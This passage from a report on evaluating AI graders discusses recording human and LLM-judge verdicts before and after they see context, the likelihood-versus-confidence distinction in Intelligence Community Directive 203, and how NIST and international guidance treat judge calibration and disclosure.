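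If human graders recorded their verdict and confidence before seeing the context and again afterwards, the clearest benefit would be a record of each change of mind. It would show which verdicts the context corrected or spoiled, and whether confidence rose when the verdict stayed the same. Committing to a label first would also have kept the labels in the catalogue audit independent of the judge's verdict. The labelling form displayed that verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulled the labels towards it.

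The main objection to having graders record a verdict before they see the context is anchoring. They may defend that verdict and so ignore good context as well as bad. Answering twice could also raise confidence by itself, which Oskamp's experiment did not rule out. A team can check for both effects by adding one group that sees the context from the start and another that judges twice without any context. If the first group is more accurate than the graders who recorded a verdict before seeing the context, anchoring is reducing accuracy.

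LLM judges need a different arrangement, in which the second verdict comes from a new conversation. If the judge gives its first verdict and then receives the context in the same conversation, the verdict appears as its own earlier answer, and models tend to be more confident in answers that appear to be theirs. A model has no memory of a separate conversation, so the team can provide the context in a new one and get the same before-and-after record without the first verdict influencing the second. Systems that search the web when the judge is unsure could also get the second verdict this way.

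### Separating the probability from its basis

Two graders can have different reasons for being 60% sure that an answer is right. One may have no source and be guessing from the answer's style, while the other has read the source and found it ambiguous. The first grader's verdict could easily change if someone supplied the source.

Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets analytic standards for US intelligence analysts, uses "likelihood" for the probability of an event and "confidence" for how well the evidence and reasoning support the judgement. It assigns probability ranges to likelihood terms, such as 55% to 80% for "likely". Under the directive, analysts must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

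In calibration research, a grader's confidence is what the directive calls likelihood. A report on graders therefore needs an equivalent of the directive's confidence, and a plain description of what the grader saw works well. A separate rating of evidence quality might also help, but it would need testing, because a grader that reads more could raise the rating without good reason.

### Official guidance and current practice

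Government guidance for outside evaluators covers some of this. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of institutes from nine countries and the European Union. It recommends checking LLM judges against human judgements on a representative sample, running several trials per item, reporting uncertainty, and using the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every model being compared.

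The network addresses calibration in one sentence, where it tells evaluators to check "the bias and calibration of the grader". It doesn't specify a measure, and "calibration" could also mean that the grader's marks match those of human graders. Nor does it ask for accuracy and confidence with and without context. It does recommend keeping full logs of the judge's inputs and outputs, along with the prompt templates. Anyone with those logs and the human labels could see what the judge was shown and, if the judge had stated its confidence, calculate the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. Readers benefit only if evaluators also publish the logs, which the network's recommendation doesn't include.

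The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft on automated benchmark tests, AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, one of the draft's three parts covers analysing and reporting results, and adoption is voluntary. A companion publication, AI 800-3, recommends statistical models for measuring the uncertainty of benchmark scores and demonstrates them on 22 language models. In November 2026, NIST asked for comments on another draft, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the help that AI gives people beyond what they could do without it. Studies of uplift already compare people with and without AI, so asking participants how sure they are would add a measure of overconfidence with little extra work.

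Developers disclose less than this guidance calls for. The model reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense examined omit calibration, and a developer that doesn't report its own model's calibration is unlikely to report the calibration of the judge that graded it. These figures are most needed in specialised fields, because RAND, a research organisation, finds that LLM judges are especially prone to disagree with experts on scientific and safety-critical material.

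Research papers can be more open. The catalogue audit takes only a few sentences to report both kinds of judging error, the flaw in its labelling form, and the fact that the judge came from the same company as one of the four models under test, along with a check for favouritism. The check found no sign of favouritism, as the judge's net error was −4.1 points on that company's model and −3.9 on the other three.
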